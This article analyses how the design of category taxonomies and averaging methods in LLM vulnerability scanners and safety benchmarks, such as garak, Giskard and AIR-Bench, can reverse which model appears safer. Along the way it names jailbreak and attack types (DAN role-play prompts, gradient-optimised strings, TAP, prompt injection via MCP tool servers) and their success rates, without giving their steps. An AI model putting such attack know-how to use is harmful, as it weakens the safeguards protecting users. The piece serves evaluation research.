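# How the structure of a vulnerability taxonomy can distort safety comparisons between AI models

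## What scanners report and how a taxonomy shapes the score

A vulnerability scanner for language models sends a set of attacks to a model, judges the responses and reports where the model failed. Most of the attacks are text, such as a request for malware, a prompt telling the model to play a character without rules, or a half-finished slur for it to complete. Safety benchmarks do much the same with a fixed set of questions. Both kinds of test produce thousands of verdicts, so somebody has to sort them into categories and reduce the categories to a few scores, which people then use to choose between models. The scheme of categories is called a taxonomy, and its design can change which model looks safer even when every response stays the same.

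Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran several scanners against four models, including Meta's LLaMA 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sorted the attacks from one scanner, an open-source tool associated with Nvidia called garak, into four categories. GPT-4o looks safer when all of garak's prompts are counted together, since 23.8% of attacks succeeded against it and 26.4% against LLaMA. But LLaMA looks safer when the four category rates are averaged, at 35.5% against 45.3% for GPT-4o. The ranking changes because GPT-4o failed less often in by far the largest category and more often in the other three.

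A rank reversal occurs when two models change order because the scoring changed, even though their responses did not. This case shows that a rank reversal can happen with real data. It is weak evidence about the two models themselves, because Brokman and colleagues also checked garak's verdicts by hand and found margins of error between about 11% and 17% in three of the four categories.

### From prompt to report

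garak keeps the stages of a scan in separate components, which makes it easy to see where the taxonomy enters. By late 2026 garak had reached version 0.18.0 and more than 190 probes. A probe is a group of test prompts that look for one kind of failure. The user names a target, which can be a bare model or a whole application with guardrails around it, and by default the tool runs every active probe and asks for five responses to each prompt.

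A judge, which garak calls a "detector", then decides whether each response counts as a failure. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a detector looks for a single failure mode. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes simple detectors that search the response for strings such as "Developer Mode", and one that looks up a recommended software package in a public index to see whether it exists. It also describes trained classifiers that detect toxicity and misleading claims. The detector gives each response a score, and the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation* counts 0.5 or more as a hit, meaning a successful attack. Since garak runs each probe with the detectors recommended for that probe, "failures" in different parts of the scan may come from quite different tests.

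The run now has the number of responses and the number of hits for every pair of probe and judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful, so a lower ASR is safer.

garak groups results into categories only after this. It files its probes in modules by type of weakness and also tags them with entries from outside schemes, including the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (a list of leading risks from a software security organisation), the AI Vulnerability Database and the EU AI Act. A command-line option regroups the results under the user's chosen scheme. garak's *Reporting* describes a finished report with modules or taxonomy entries at the top, probes inside them, and detectors under each probe. A category at the lowest level of a nested scheme like this is a leaf category. Under a sample report on GPT-4, Derczynski and colleagues warn that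 different groupings lead to different top-level results, and advise users to pick a taxonomy that suits the target's context. garak also logs the prompts, responses and results, so an analyst can regroup an old run without sending the model new prompts.

Other tools differ in the details, but Brokman and colleagues found that all four scanners they examined pair attacks with judges and compile the failures at the end. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a framework for building such tests, with judges that can answer true or false or use a graded scale. Giskard, from a company of the same name, gives a final grade from A to D, based on the proportion and severity of successful probes, according to Giskard's *Vulnerability Scanning*. Meta's CyberSecEval, now in its fourth version, has eight types of test. A high score is bad on the one that measures how often a model refuses harmless requests but good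 on the one that measures how well it repairs security flaws, so a plain average over the eight would mean very little.

Benchmarks raise the same issue. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five existing benchmarks into one score for each of 24 models, on a scale where higher is safer.

### Weights that nobody chose

A little notation covers most of these scores. Let f(m,c) be the failure rate of model m in category c, and let w(c) be the weight of that category. The score is

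S(m) = Σ w(c) · f(m,c), summed over all categories c, with weights that add up to 1.

Suppose category c contains n(c) of the scan's N tests. Model m then fails n(c) · f(m,c) tests in that category. Adding up the failures across categories and dividing by N gives the pooled average, or micro-average, which is the formula above with w(c) = n(c)/N. The equal-category average, or macro-average, is the mean of the category rates, so each of the K categories has w(c) = 1/K.

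The pooled average and the equal-category average both weight the categories, even if the analyst never thinks about weights. A category's weight depends on how many tests it has in the pooled average, and on how many categories the taxonomy has in the equal-category average. A category's implied weight is the share of the final score it receives this way.

Giskard's *AI Vulnerability Categories* illustrates the effect. It lists 54 probes in eleven categories, ranging from 17 probes for harmful content to one for training data extraction. Giskard maps its categories to the OWASP Top 10, but four of the eleven, containing 22 of the 54 probes, have no counterpart there. The table gives the implied weights of four categories under three ways of scoring. The last column counts only the 32 probes in categories that map to the OWASP list.

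| Category | Probes | Every probe equal | Every category equal | OWASP-mapped probes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content generation | 17 | 31.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 13 | 24.1% | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Training data extraction | 1 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| Legal and financial risk | 1 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

An analyst would get these weights by averaging over the catalogue as it stands. Giskard's own weights differ because its grade also depends on severity. Harmful content falls from nearly a third of the score to nothing, while prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's original instructions) rises from a tenth to two fifths. Counting individual prompts would give another set of weights, because one probe may send many more prompts than another.

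HELM Safety's score is the mean of five benchmark scores, so each benchmark contributes one fifth. BBQ, which tests for social bias, lists 58,492 questions, and SimpleSafetyTests lists 100 prompts, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt moves the final score as much as about 585 BBQ questions. This weighting may well be sensible, as few people would want bias questions to make up 60% of a safety score merely because a template can generate thousands of them. But the weights are equal across benchmarks, not across the six risks that Kaiyom and colleagues use to describe their coverage. Discrimination has its own benchmark and so gets at least a fifth of the score, while harassment shares both of its benchmarks with other risks.

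Weights matter to a ranking only where the models trade places across categories. For two models A and B,

S(A) − S(B) = Σ w(c) · [f(A,c) − f(B,c)].

If A does at least as well as B in every category and better in at least one, no bracket is positive and at least one is negative, so A has the lower score under any choice of positive weights. A then dominates B, and reweighting the categories cannot change their order, though redrawing the categories might. If each model does better in at least one category, either can be ranked first by putting nearly all the weight on a category where it does better.

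### Three reasons for a different score

Two published scores can differ because the models behaved differently, which is what readers usually want to know. They can also differ because the evaluations used different prompts or judges, sorted the same verdicts into different categories, or calculated the score with a different formula. Kaiyom and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4 Turbo scored better than GPT-4o mini on one benchmark's plain prompts, but worse when automatically generated attack text was added to those prompts.

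Only this last source of difference is a matter of taxonomy, and it is easy to isolate. If we keep the stored responses and verdicts and recompute the score under another scheme, any change in the score must come from the sorting and combining. Dropping a category from a finished run changes only the scoring, but adding one requires new prompts and responses, so the new score reflects both the models' behaviour on those prompts and the new weights.

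### When attack success rates can be compared

Recomputing a score shows that it depends on the taxonomy, but not whether either version was a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question using the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand. An ASR is an estimate, computed from one particular set of attacks. The estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate, here the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds, and a claim that one model is safer than another is a claim about this quantity.

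To pin the estimand down, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model with three parts. The first is a standard for what counts as success, which the judge only approximates. The second is a goal distribution, which states how likely each kind of harmful request is. The third is a set of conditions covering such things as the attacker's resources and information. They then give a two-part condition that is sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

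- Conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the two estimands as evidence for the claim at issue.
- Measurement validity: the ASRs are valid measurements of those estimands.

Their analogy for a failure of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Nobody would accept that comparison, yet they found similar ones in the literature on jailbreaks, the prompts and settings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one on the same model. The established method got one response per request, while the new one got 392 and kept the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about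 98%. Much of the gap could therefore have come from the number of tries, so the two rates are not a sound basis for calling the new method more effective.

Measurement validity can fail even when the estimands match. The expected ASR is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where α is the true probability of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have α = 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Poor prompts also undermine validity. Of ten prompts that an earlier study filed under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly break the relevant OpenAI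 policy.

Suppose the goal distribution places a share π(c) of all attack goals in category c, and model m fails there with probability α(m,c). The overall probability of a successful attack is then Σ π(c) · α(m,c), which has the same form as S(m), with π(c) in place of w(c). Using S(m) to estimate an overall success rate therefore assumes that w(c) is the share of attacks that will fall in category c. Changing the mix of categories changes what the score estimates.

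In a hypothetical example, model A fails 10% of the time in one category and 50% in another, while model B fails 20% of the time in both. If the first category makes up 80% of attacks, A's overall failure rate is 18% and B's is 20%. With an even split, A's rate rises to 30% and B's stays at 20%. A has the lower rate only when the first category makes up more than 75% of attacks. Both comparisons are coherent because each applies the same mix of attacks to both models, but a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell which mix produced it.

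Even equal weights imply that every category supplies the same share of attacks, however many categories the designer drew. Weights can also represent how bad a failure would be. That is reasonable, but the result is then closer to an index of expected harm than to a success rate, and it needs its own justification.

Comparing categories within a single model is harder still. Chouldechova and colleagues note that benchmark designers rarely calibrate difficulty across risk areas, so a model may face an easy test on adult content and a much harder one on hate. They accept such comparisons when the prompts in each area reflect what users of a deployed system actually request. The usual prompt lists, which dataset authors compile by rules of thumb, don't reflect those requests, and a high rate in one category may only mean that its prompts were more effective at bypassing the model's safeguards.

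Derczynski and colleagues, who build the garak scanner, wrote in 2024 that it would be "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark, because users customise each run and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. This objection applies most to comparisons between runs with different settings, and less when two models face identical probes and judges. garak's reports have since begun to rate a target relative to other recently tested systems, and garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* offers a single number for users who must have one, on condition that they compare it only within the same version and configuration. The tool prints a checksum with that number, and scores with different checksums are not comparable. Even with the same version and configuration, users still have to judge whether garak's mix of attacks resembles the one their own system will face.

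## Categories with unequal numbers of tests

The number of tests in a category determines its weight in a pooled average, but may have little to do with how much the category matters. For example, an attack that takes a lot of computation to construct may supply only a few dozen prompts.

### The garak comparison in detail

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research tested the scanners garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval in the second half of 2024. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models: LLaMA 3 8B, GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R and Mistral Small. Each scanner judged its own attacks, and the team then labelled 1,045 responses by hand to measure how often the scanners were wrong. Because the scanners use different attacks, the team grouped about 35 attack types under a few broad headings.

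Four of those headings cover garak's attacks. Jailbreaks include role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN). Gradient-based attacks use text that an algorithm has optimised using a model's internal calculations. Context-and-continuation attacks try to draw out biased or offensive text, and code-generation attacks ask for malware. The last two columns of the table show how many points each category adds to the difference between the models' scores (GPT-4o's minus LLaMA's), so a positive number favours LLaMA.

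| Category | Prompts | Pooled weight | LLaMA ASR | GPT-4o ASR | Effect on pooled gap | Effect on equal-category gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 20.3% | 39.0% | 55.0% | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Gradient-based | 41 | 1.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 72.3% | 21.0% | 11.0% | −7.2 | −2.5 |
| Code generation | 252 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 65.0% | +1.2 | +4.8 |
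| Total | 3,947 | 100% | | | −2.6 | +9.8 |

The bottom row shows the reversal described earlier. GPT-4o's ASR is 2.6 points lower than LLaMA's when prompts are pooled, but 9.8 points higher when categories are weighted equally. Its advantage on pooled prompts comes entirely from context and continuation.

GPT-4o does 10 points better than LLaMA in context and continuation, and on average 16.4 points worse in the other three categories. If context and continuation has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, the two models tie when 10w = 16.4(1 − w), which gives w = 16.4/26.4, or about 62%. GPT-4o looks safer above that weight, and LLaMA looks safer below it. If the other prompt counts and all the failure rates stayed the same, the pooled scores would tie at about 1,825 context-and-continuation prompts, roughly a thousand fewer than garak shipped with, and LLaMA would lead if there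 were fewer still. Mistral Small is third and Command R last under both formulas.

Judge error matters most in the context and continuation category, where the margin of error was 15.4 points for LLaMA and 13.2 points for GPT-4o. Both exceed the 10-point difference between the models. Since the category has 72% of the weight, an error of 13.2 points would move GPT-4o's pooled score by about 9.5 points, more than three times the pooled gap. The judges may be even less accurate in ordinary use, because Brokman and colleagues labelled only responses with a clear outcome. (Their printed margins for gradient-based attacks, between 0.05% and 0.2%, are implausibly small and are probably fractions misprinted as percentages.) The models also date from 2024, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about current systems.

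### The same check on newer results

A more recent set of garak results also reverses. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tests whether models trained to reason step by step are easier to attack than similar models without that training. It reports average ASRs across all 35 probes for three pairs of models. The probes fall into seven categories, including one with 17 DAN jailbreaks and two with a single probe each. The right-hand column below gives the average of the seven published category rates, weighted equally.

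| Model | Reasoning model? | Published average | Equal-category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 34.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 39.1% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | Yes | 53.5% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 58.6% | 53.1% |

R1 drops from first place to fourth, V3 takes the lead, and Nemotron rises from fifth to second. The order of the three models near 39% in the published column means little, because multiplying the category rates by the probe counts gives totals that differ from the published ones by up to 2.6 points. But R1 still beats V3 in that recalculation, so the reversal between the two DeepSeek models doesn't depend on the discrepancy.

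Weighting the categories equally also reverses the paper's headline result. Krishna and colleagues found reasoning models slightly more robust on average than non-reasoning models, with an attack success rate of 42.5% against 45.5%. With equal weights, the reasoning models are slightly less robust, at 45.1% against 44.4%.

R1's lead over V3 in the pooled ranking depends on eight probes outweighing two. R1's advantage comes from malware requests and cross-site scripting (getting the model to write code that could steal data through a user's browser), which have four probes each. V3's advantage comes from two attacks with one probe each. One appends a strange string to the prompt, and the other, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), builds a jailbreak automatically over several steps. TAP succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and 3.7% against V3. Krishna and colleagues suggest that R1 kept its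 lead because the probes on which it failed badly were few compared with the many DAN probes. The DAN probes shrink the gap but don't determine which model ranks higher, because V3 and R1 have almost the same DAN rate (26.0% and 26.2%).

Such reversals don't always occur, however. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as agents using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Its 245 cases cover five domains, four with 53 to 56 cases each and one, browser automation, with 30. Recomputing the overall ASR as an equal average of the five domains shifts no score by more than 1.7 points and moves no model past another, though it breaks a tie at 37.55% between GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 in favour of GPT-5.

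That benchmark is fairly balanced by domain but very unbalanced by the origin of the attack. About 75% of the cases attack through the tool server, 13% through the user's input and 12% through the host, the software that coordinates the agent. Host attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average, so they account for about a quarter of all successful attacks. If each origin had a third of the weight, host attacks alone would contribute 27 points to the average score. Reweighting the origins could therefore change the ranking of the models even if reweighting the domains does not.

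The test set in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) is closer to balanced. Contreras wrote a safety policy for each of ten domains and generated 25 prompts per policy, then discarded 24 prompts that the automated judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 20 to 25 per domain. His published scores average the ten domains equally. Pooling the prompts instead would give each domain between 8.8% and 11.1% of the weight and change a model's score by at most 2.5 points. In principle, this could reorder the top five models, which are within 0.9 points of each other, but a gap that small is hard to interpret under any weighting.

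Adding a group of tests also changes an average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured eight attack methods on three models. Under one of its three evaluation procedures, the mean success rate was 68.3%, but including the same requests sent without any attack lowered it to 62.1%. In its experiments, the order of some attack methods reversed, but the overall order of the models did not.

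### Imbalance in the datasets

Scanners and benchmarks often reuse prompts from older datasets, along with their uneven coverage of categories. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the categories of ten earlier safety datasets and broke up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the prompts into the new categories, and four authors reviewed those that didn't fit, revising the categories until they agreed that no more changes were needed. The final taxonomy has 44 categories in four broad domains. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented in the earlier datasets, while self-harm had less than a third as many tests as fraud.

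A single dataset can be even more uneven. *Safety Paradox* (2026) includes a breakdown of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini classified 296 of them as illegal activity and 8 as privacy violation, so illegal activity has 57% of the weight in a pooled AdvBench score and privacy has 1.5%. Another classifier or set of categories would give different shares, but the dataset would still have far more prompts about illegal activity than about privacy.

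SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories. Many categories had too few usable prompts in the earlier datasets, so Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts. With equal counts, the pooled average and the equal-category average are the same. Xie and colleagues also argue that fine-grained categories let users leave out behavior they consider acceptable, such as a model giving legal advice.

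Giving every category the same number of prompts keeps prompt counts from accidentally giving some categories more weight than others. But a domain's weight still depends on how many categories it is divided into. A broad domain with twice as many categories as another gets twice the weight, and splitting one category into two would double its weight relative to each of the other categories.

### Possible grounds for the weights

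Weighting by the number of prompts suits a random sample of logged attacks, because the counts then reflect the mix of attacks the system faces. The garak prompts in Brokman and colleagues' study aren't such a sample, and nobody has shown that 72% of attacks on chatbots involve context and continuation. Zong and colleagues say they designed their mix of attacks to mirror realistic threats, and they justify the large share of server attacks on the grounds that agents have to trust many third-party tools. That is a plausible reason for a large share, but we can't tell from it whether the share should be 75% or 50%.

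Equal weights need no data about attacks, and they keep a large category from dominating the average. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) prefers equal-class averages on imbalanced safety datasets for this reason, though it is discussing the F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds the right items without false alarms. The average ASR in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) matches the unweighted mean of the rates for six categories, including privacy, hate and misinformation. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows the right weights, but they are still an assumption about the mix of attacks.

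Real-world frequency is a better basis for estimating how often users will get a harmful response. Using it requires estimating how common each kind of request is, which will differ between, say, a homework helper and a coding agent.

Weighting by severity needs a sound scale of harm, and such scales are rare in safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 36 distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for their levels.

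### Weighting by real-world frequency

Yu and colleagues also tried out frequency weights on real results. They took refusal rates for 20 models from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and looked at four of its categories. They estimated how common each category is in practice from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions between users and chatbots. For each model and category they then calculated

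calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

If a refusal counts as safe and any other response counts as a failure, this is the expected number of failures per user query. An estimated 0.05% of queries were about self-harm, 0.14% about hate and toxicity, 0.79% about violence and extremism, and 5.93% about sexual content.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the sexual-content prompts and 84.8% of the violence prompts, which looks like much the same performance. After calibration, sexual content produces about 115 failures per 10,000 queries and violence about 12. (A table in the main text of the paper swaps these two categories, but the figures in its appendix are consistent with the formula.)

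Yu and colleagues say that this calibration "preserves model rankings". That must be true within a category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. They don't add the categories together, but anyone who wants one score per model will have to, and the rankings can then change.

Adding the four calibrated frequencies for each of the 20 models gives a prevalence-weighted ranking. Twelve models rank differently than they do under an equal average of the same four categories, but none moves more than three places and only 10 of the 190 possible pairs reverse. Claude 3 Opus falls from third under the equal average to fifth, while Llama 3 8B rises from fourth to third.

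| Category | Share of weight by prevalence | Claude 3 Opus failures | Llama 3 8B failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 2.0% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 11.4% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Sexual content | 85.8% | 31.2% | 19.8% |

Opus does better than Llama in three of the four categories, and its average failure rate is lower when the categories are weighted equally (14.9% against 17.1%). But Opus does worse on sexual content, which makes up 86% of the weight when categories are weighted by prevalence. With that weighting, Opus has about 200 expected failures per 10,000 queries, against 137 for Llama. Most of the ranking is the same under both weightings. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku stay first and second, and the weakest models stay near the bottom.

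The prevalence-weighted ranking accounts for how common each category is, but not for how much harm a failure does. By these estimates sexual content is about 119 times as common as self-harm, so a self-harm failure would have to be about 119 times as bad for the two categories to matter equally. Yu and colleagues note that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a frequent minor harm, and they warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users. The ranking also assumes that models fail on real requests as often as they fail on the benchmark's prompts, which may be much more or less provocative.

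### Noise in small categories

Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to real-world prevalence, which would make a pooled average easier to interpret. But rare categories would then have very few prompts. With 1,000 prompts and the four prevalences above, self-harm would get seven, so one changed verdict would move its failure rate by 14 points.

The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, the typical size of the error from testing a limited sample. If a category has n prompts and a failure rate f, and each prompt is an independent trial, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n). For GPT-4o in the garak results, it is 7.8 percentage points for the 41 gradient-based prompts and 0.6 percentage points for the 2,852 context-and-continuation prompts.

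A pooled average gives the noisy category very little weight. An equal-category average over K categories gives it as much as any other, and has a standard error of

(1/K) · √(Σ f(c)(1 − f(c))/n(c)).

GPT-4o's average has a standard error of 2.1 points when categories are weighted equally, compared with 0.6 when prompts are pooled. More than four fifths of the equal-weight variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the gradient-based category, which has 1% of the prompts. The gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA is 9.8 points with a standard error of 3.0 under equal weighting, and 2.6 points with a standard error of 0.9 under pooling. Sampling noise would not easily explain either gap. These standard errors understate the uncertainty, because prompts within a category are often close variants of one another and tend to succeed or fail together.

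The reasoning-model results are less certain. Every TAP rate that Krishna and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests about 27 attempts per model, probably nine prompts tried three times each. That is enough to show that R1 was far more vulnerable to TAP than V3, but not enough to support a reversal between reasoning and non-reasoning models as groups. When the categories have equal weight, the two groups' averages differ by only 0.7 points, and sampling error in the TAP category alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. The equally weighted results therefore do not show that either group is safer.

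Equal category sizes don't solve the problem if every category is small. In Contreras's ten-domain evaluation, one verdict in a domain of 22 prompts changes the domain score by 4.5 points and the overall score by almost half a point, so changing two verdicts would close the gap between first and fifth place. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any pair of models, even though the top and bottom scores were 34 points apart, and attributed this to having only ten domain scores per model. His test was also less sensitive than it could have been, because it treated the large differences between easy and hard domains as noise even though all the models had faced the same domains.

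SORRY-Bench has a similar limitation at the category level. With ten prompts, a category's failure rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so it would be rash to rank two models on self-harm alone. The standard error of the overall rate is much smaller, at most 2.4 points for 440 independent prompts.

A category's weight doesn't have to match its share of the prompts. A tester can include enough prompts to measure every category properly, then apply weights that suit the question. For a given total number of prompts, the overall score is most precise when each category's share is proportional to w(c) · √(f(c)(1 − f(c))), where w(c) is the category's weight and f(c) is its failure rate. Categories therefore need more prompts when their weight is high or their failure rate is close to 50%. A tester who also wants a reliable result for a rare category, such as self-harm,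 has to give it more prompts than its weight would suggest.

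## Splitting and merging categories in a hierarchy

The shape of a nested taxonomy, like the number of prompts, affects how much each subject counts. The two obvious ways to average over the hierarchy usually weight subjects differently.

Level-by-level averaging starts at the bottom of the tree and gives each category the plain mean of the categories directly beneath it. A leaf category's weight is then

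w(leaf) = 1/s₁ × 1/s₂ × … × 1/s_d,

where d is the number of levels. At each level on the path down to the leaf, s is the number of categories that share a parent, counting the one on the path. Leaf averaging ignores the upper levels and takes the mean of all the leaves. With L leaves in total, each leaf has weight 1/L, and a branch containing b leaves has weight b/L. The two methods give a top-level branch the same weight only if it has exactly the average number of leaves.

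Dividing an inheritance raises the same problem. Suppose six grandchildren inherit, two of them children of one son and four of another. Splitting the money equally between the two families gives the first two a quarter each and the other four an eighth, while splitting it by head gives everyone a sixth. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked people to act as executors in this case. Most people divided the money by head either way, but 25% gave the families equal sums when asked first for an amount per family, compared with 8.5% when asked only about the grandchildren.

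### The garak results under different trees

The table arranges the four garak categories in different ways. GPT-4o did better than LLaMA only on context and continuation, so its score depends on how much weight that category gets. In the last two rows, each new subcategory has the same failure rate as the category it came from.

| Arrangement | Weight of context and continuation | LLaMA | GPT-4o | Leader |
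|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four flat categories | 25% | 35.5% | 45.3% | LLaMA by 9.8 |
| Two branches: context and continuation, and the other three | 50% | 30.6% | 33.8% | LLaMA by 3.2 |
| Context and continuation split into four, all seven leaves equal | 57.1% | 29.3% | 30.6% | LLaMA by 1.3 |
| Context and continuation split into five, all eight leaves equal | 62.5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | GPT-4o by 0.1 |

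Brokman and colleagues define these attacks as exploiting biases about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion, so a split into four categories would be natural. Adding a fifth, such as disability, would put GPT-4o ahead by 0.1 points. So small a lead is no evidence that GPT-4o is safer, but these changes would eliminate LLaMA's lead of almost 10 points without any new responses from the models.

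Splitting one of K equally weighted categories into k parts raises its weight from 1/K to k/(K + k − 1). Merging m of the K categories into one lowers their combined weight from m/K to 1/(K − m + 1). If we merge the other three garak categories and pool their 1,095 prompts, LLaMA's lead falls to 3.3 points, about the same as when the three categories share a branch.

Nesting the four original categories differently, without splitting any, can't put GPT-4o ahead of LLaMA. If every division of the tree has at least two parts, level-by-level averaging gives any one of them at most half the weight, less than the roughly 62% at which the models tie. LLaMA's lead ranges from 2.9 to 14.1 points across all possible nestings.

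Level-by-level averaging also offers some protection against splitting. If context and continuation has its own branch, dividing it into five subcategories with equal failure rates leaves its weight at 50% and the score unchanged. But real subcategories would differ in failure rate and number of prompts, so the plain mean of their rates would differ from the pooled rate for the whole category, and the score could still change slightly.

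### How AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench divide the score

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) supplied the refusal rates that Yu and colleagues reweighted by real-world frequency. Its 5,694 prompts are based on a four-level taxonomy. Four broad branches divide into 16 categories, then 45 narrower ones, and finally 314 "granular" risks.

The system and operational branch, which includes hacking and automated decisions about people, has 38 of the 314 leaves. Content safety has 79, covering violence, hate, sexual content, child harm and self-harm. Societal risks, such as political manipulation and fraud, have 52. The legal and rights-related branch has 145, nearly all of them about privacy or discrimination. The table shows the weight each branch gets when an analyst averages the categories at one level equally. Its first column also gives the branch weights under level-by-level averaging.

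| Branch | 4 branches equal | 16 categories equal | 45 categories equal | 314 leaves equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 25% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| Content safety | 25% | 31.3% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| Societal | 25% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 16.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 25% | 25.0% | 17.8% | 46.2% |

The legal branch makes up almost half the score if the 314 leaves have equal weight, but less than a fifth if the 45 categories do. Suppose model A refuses 10 points more often than model B on legal and rights-related prompts, and 5 points less often on everything else. A leads by 1.9 points overall when the leaves have equal weight, but trails by 1.3 when the four branches do and by 2.3 when the categories do.

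Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and reported overall refusal rates from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. They score each category by the mean over its prompts, but don't explain how they combine the categories into the overall rate. Every leaf has a similar number of prompts, so an average over all the prompts would be close to leaf averaging. They prepared five to ten base prompts per leaf, then made two more versions of each, one in an uncommon dialect and one that appeals to an authority.

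Privacy has 72 leaves because the taxonomy pairs eight kinds of violation, such as unauthorised disclosure, with nine kinds of data, such as health records, and makes each pair a leaf. Discrimination has 60 leaves because the taxonomy pairs three activities with 20 characteristics in the same way. If the taxonomy listed these items separately, the two subjects would have 40 leaves rather than 132, and the legal branch's share of all leaves would fall from 46% to 24%.

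Self-harm, by contrast, has three leaves: suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Leaf averaging gives self-harm 1.0% of the score and privacy 22.9%. Level-by-level averaging gives them 5% and 6.3%, which looks more reasonable, but it also produces odd weights. "Illegal drugs" is the only leaf in its category, so it gets 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1, or 2.1% of the score, which is 24 times the weight of a single privacy leaf.

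The effect also shows up in real results. The four categories that Yu and colleagues reweighted (self-harm, hate, violence and sexual content) have 3, 36, 24 and 9 leaves, respectively. Weighting each category by its number of leaves gives average failure rates of 14.2% for Claude 3 Opus and 18.7% for Llama 3 8B. Opus's lead is then twice what it was with equal weights, whereas weighting by real-world frequency had put Llama ahead.

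SALAD-Bench is another nested benchmark, with levels called domains, tasks and categories. It combines questions from eight older datasets, so a pooled score would reflect those datasets' uneven coverage.

Zeng and colleagues compared three other benchmarks with the 45 categories at AIR-Bench's third level. SALAD-Bench covered 32 of the categories, HEx-PHI 23 and HarmBench 12. The subjects that Zeng and colleagues name as missing from all three account for at least 91 of AIR-Bench's 314 leaves. They include automated decision-making, discrimination and discouraging people from voting. A missing subject has no weight under any averaging method.

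### Taxonomies built from laws and policies

The AIR-Bench taxonomy takes the risks named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies and groups them into broader categories. This makes the benchmark useful for checking whether a model follows a particular regulation or policy. But a subject also gets more leaves if one of these documents lists its parts in detail.

The category "disrupting social order", for example, comes only from Chinese regulations. It has 12 leaves, including "subverting state power" and "promoting feudal superstitions", so leaf averaging gives it four times the weight of self-harm. Promoting feudal superstitions counts as much as nuclear weapons because each is one leaf. A category also gains no weight when more documents include it. Every company's policy covers "other unlawful or criminal activities", but that category has only four leaves.

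These proportions would be hard to defend as estimates of harm or of how often users make such requests. They make more sense for a compliance check, where a company has to satisfy every item on a list, but the result still depends on who wrote the list. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of prompts overall, but the Claude 3 family averaged about 71% on the 11 categories that Zeng and colleagues matched to the "high" and "unacceptable" risk tiers of the EU AI Act.

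Company policies can also change. OpenAI dropped its specific rule on military uses in January 2024, and the newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of AIR-Bench's prompts about military matters and warfare. A score limited to risks in OpenAI's current policy would exclude those responses.

### Asking experts for the weights

Asking experts how much each category should count may not remove the distortion, because the way a taxonomy divides a subject also affects people's judgements. Psychologists call this partition dependence. When people spread money, probability or importance over a set of options, their answers depend on how the options are grouped.

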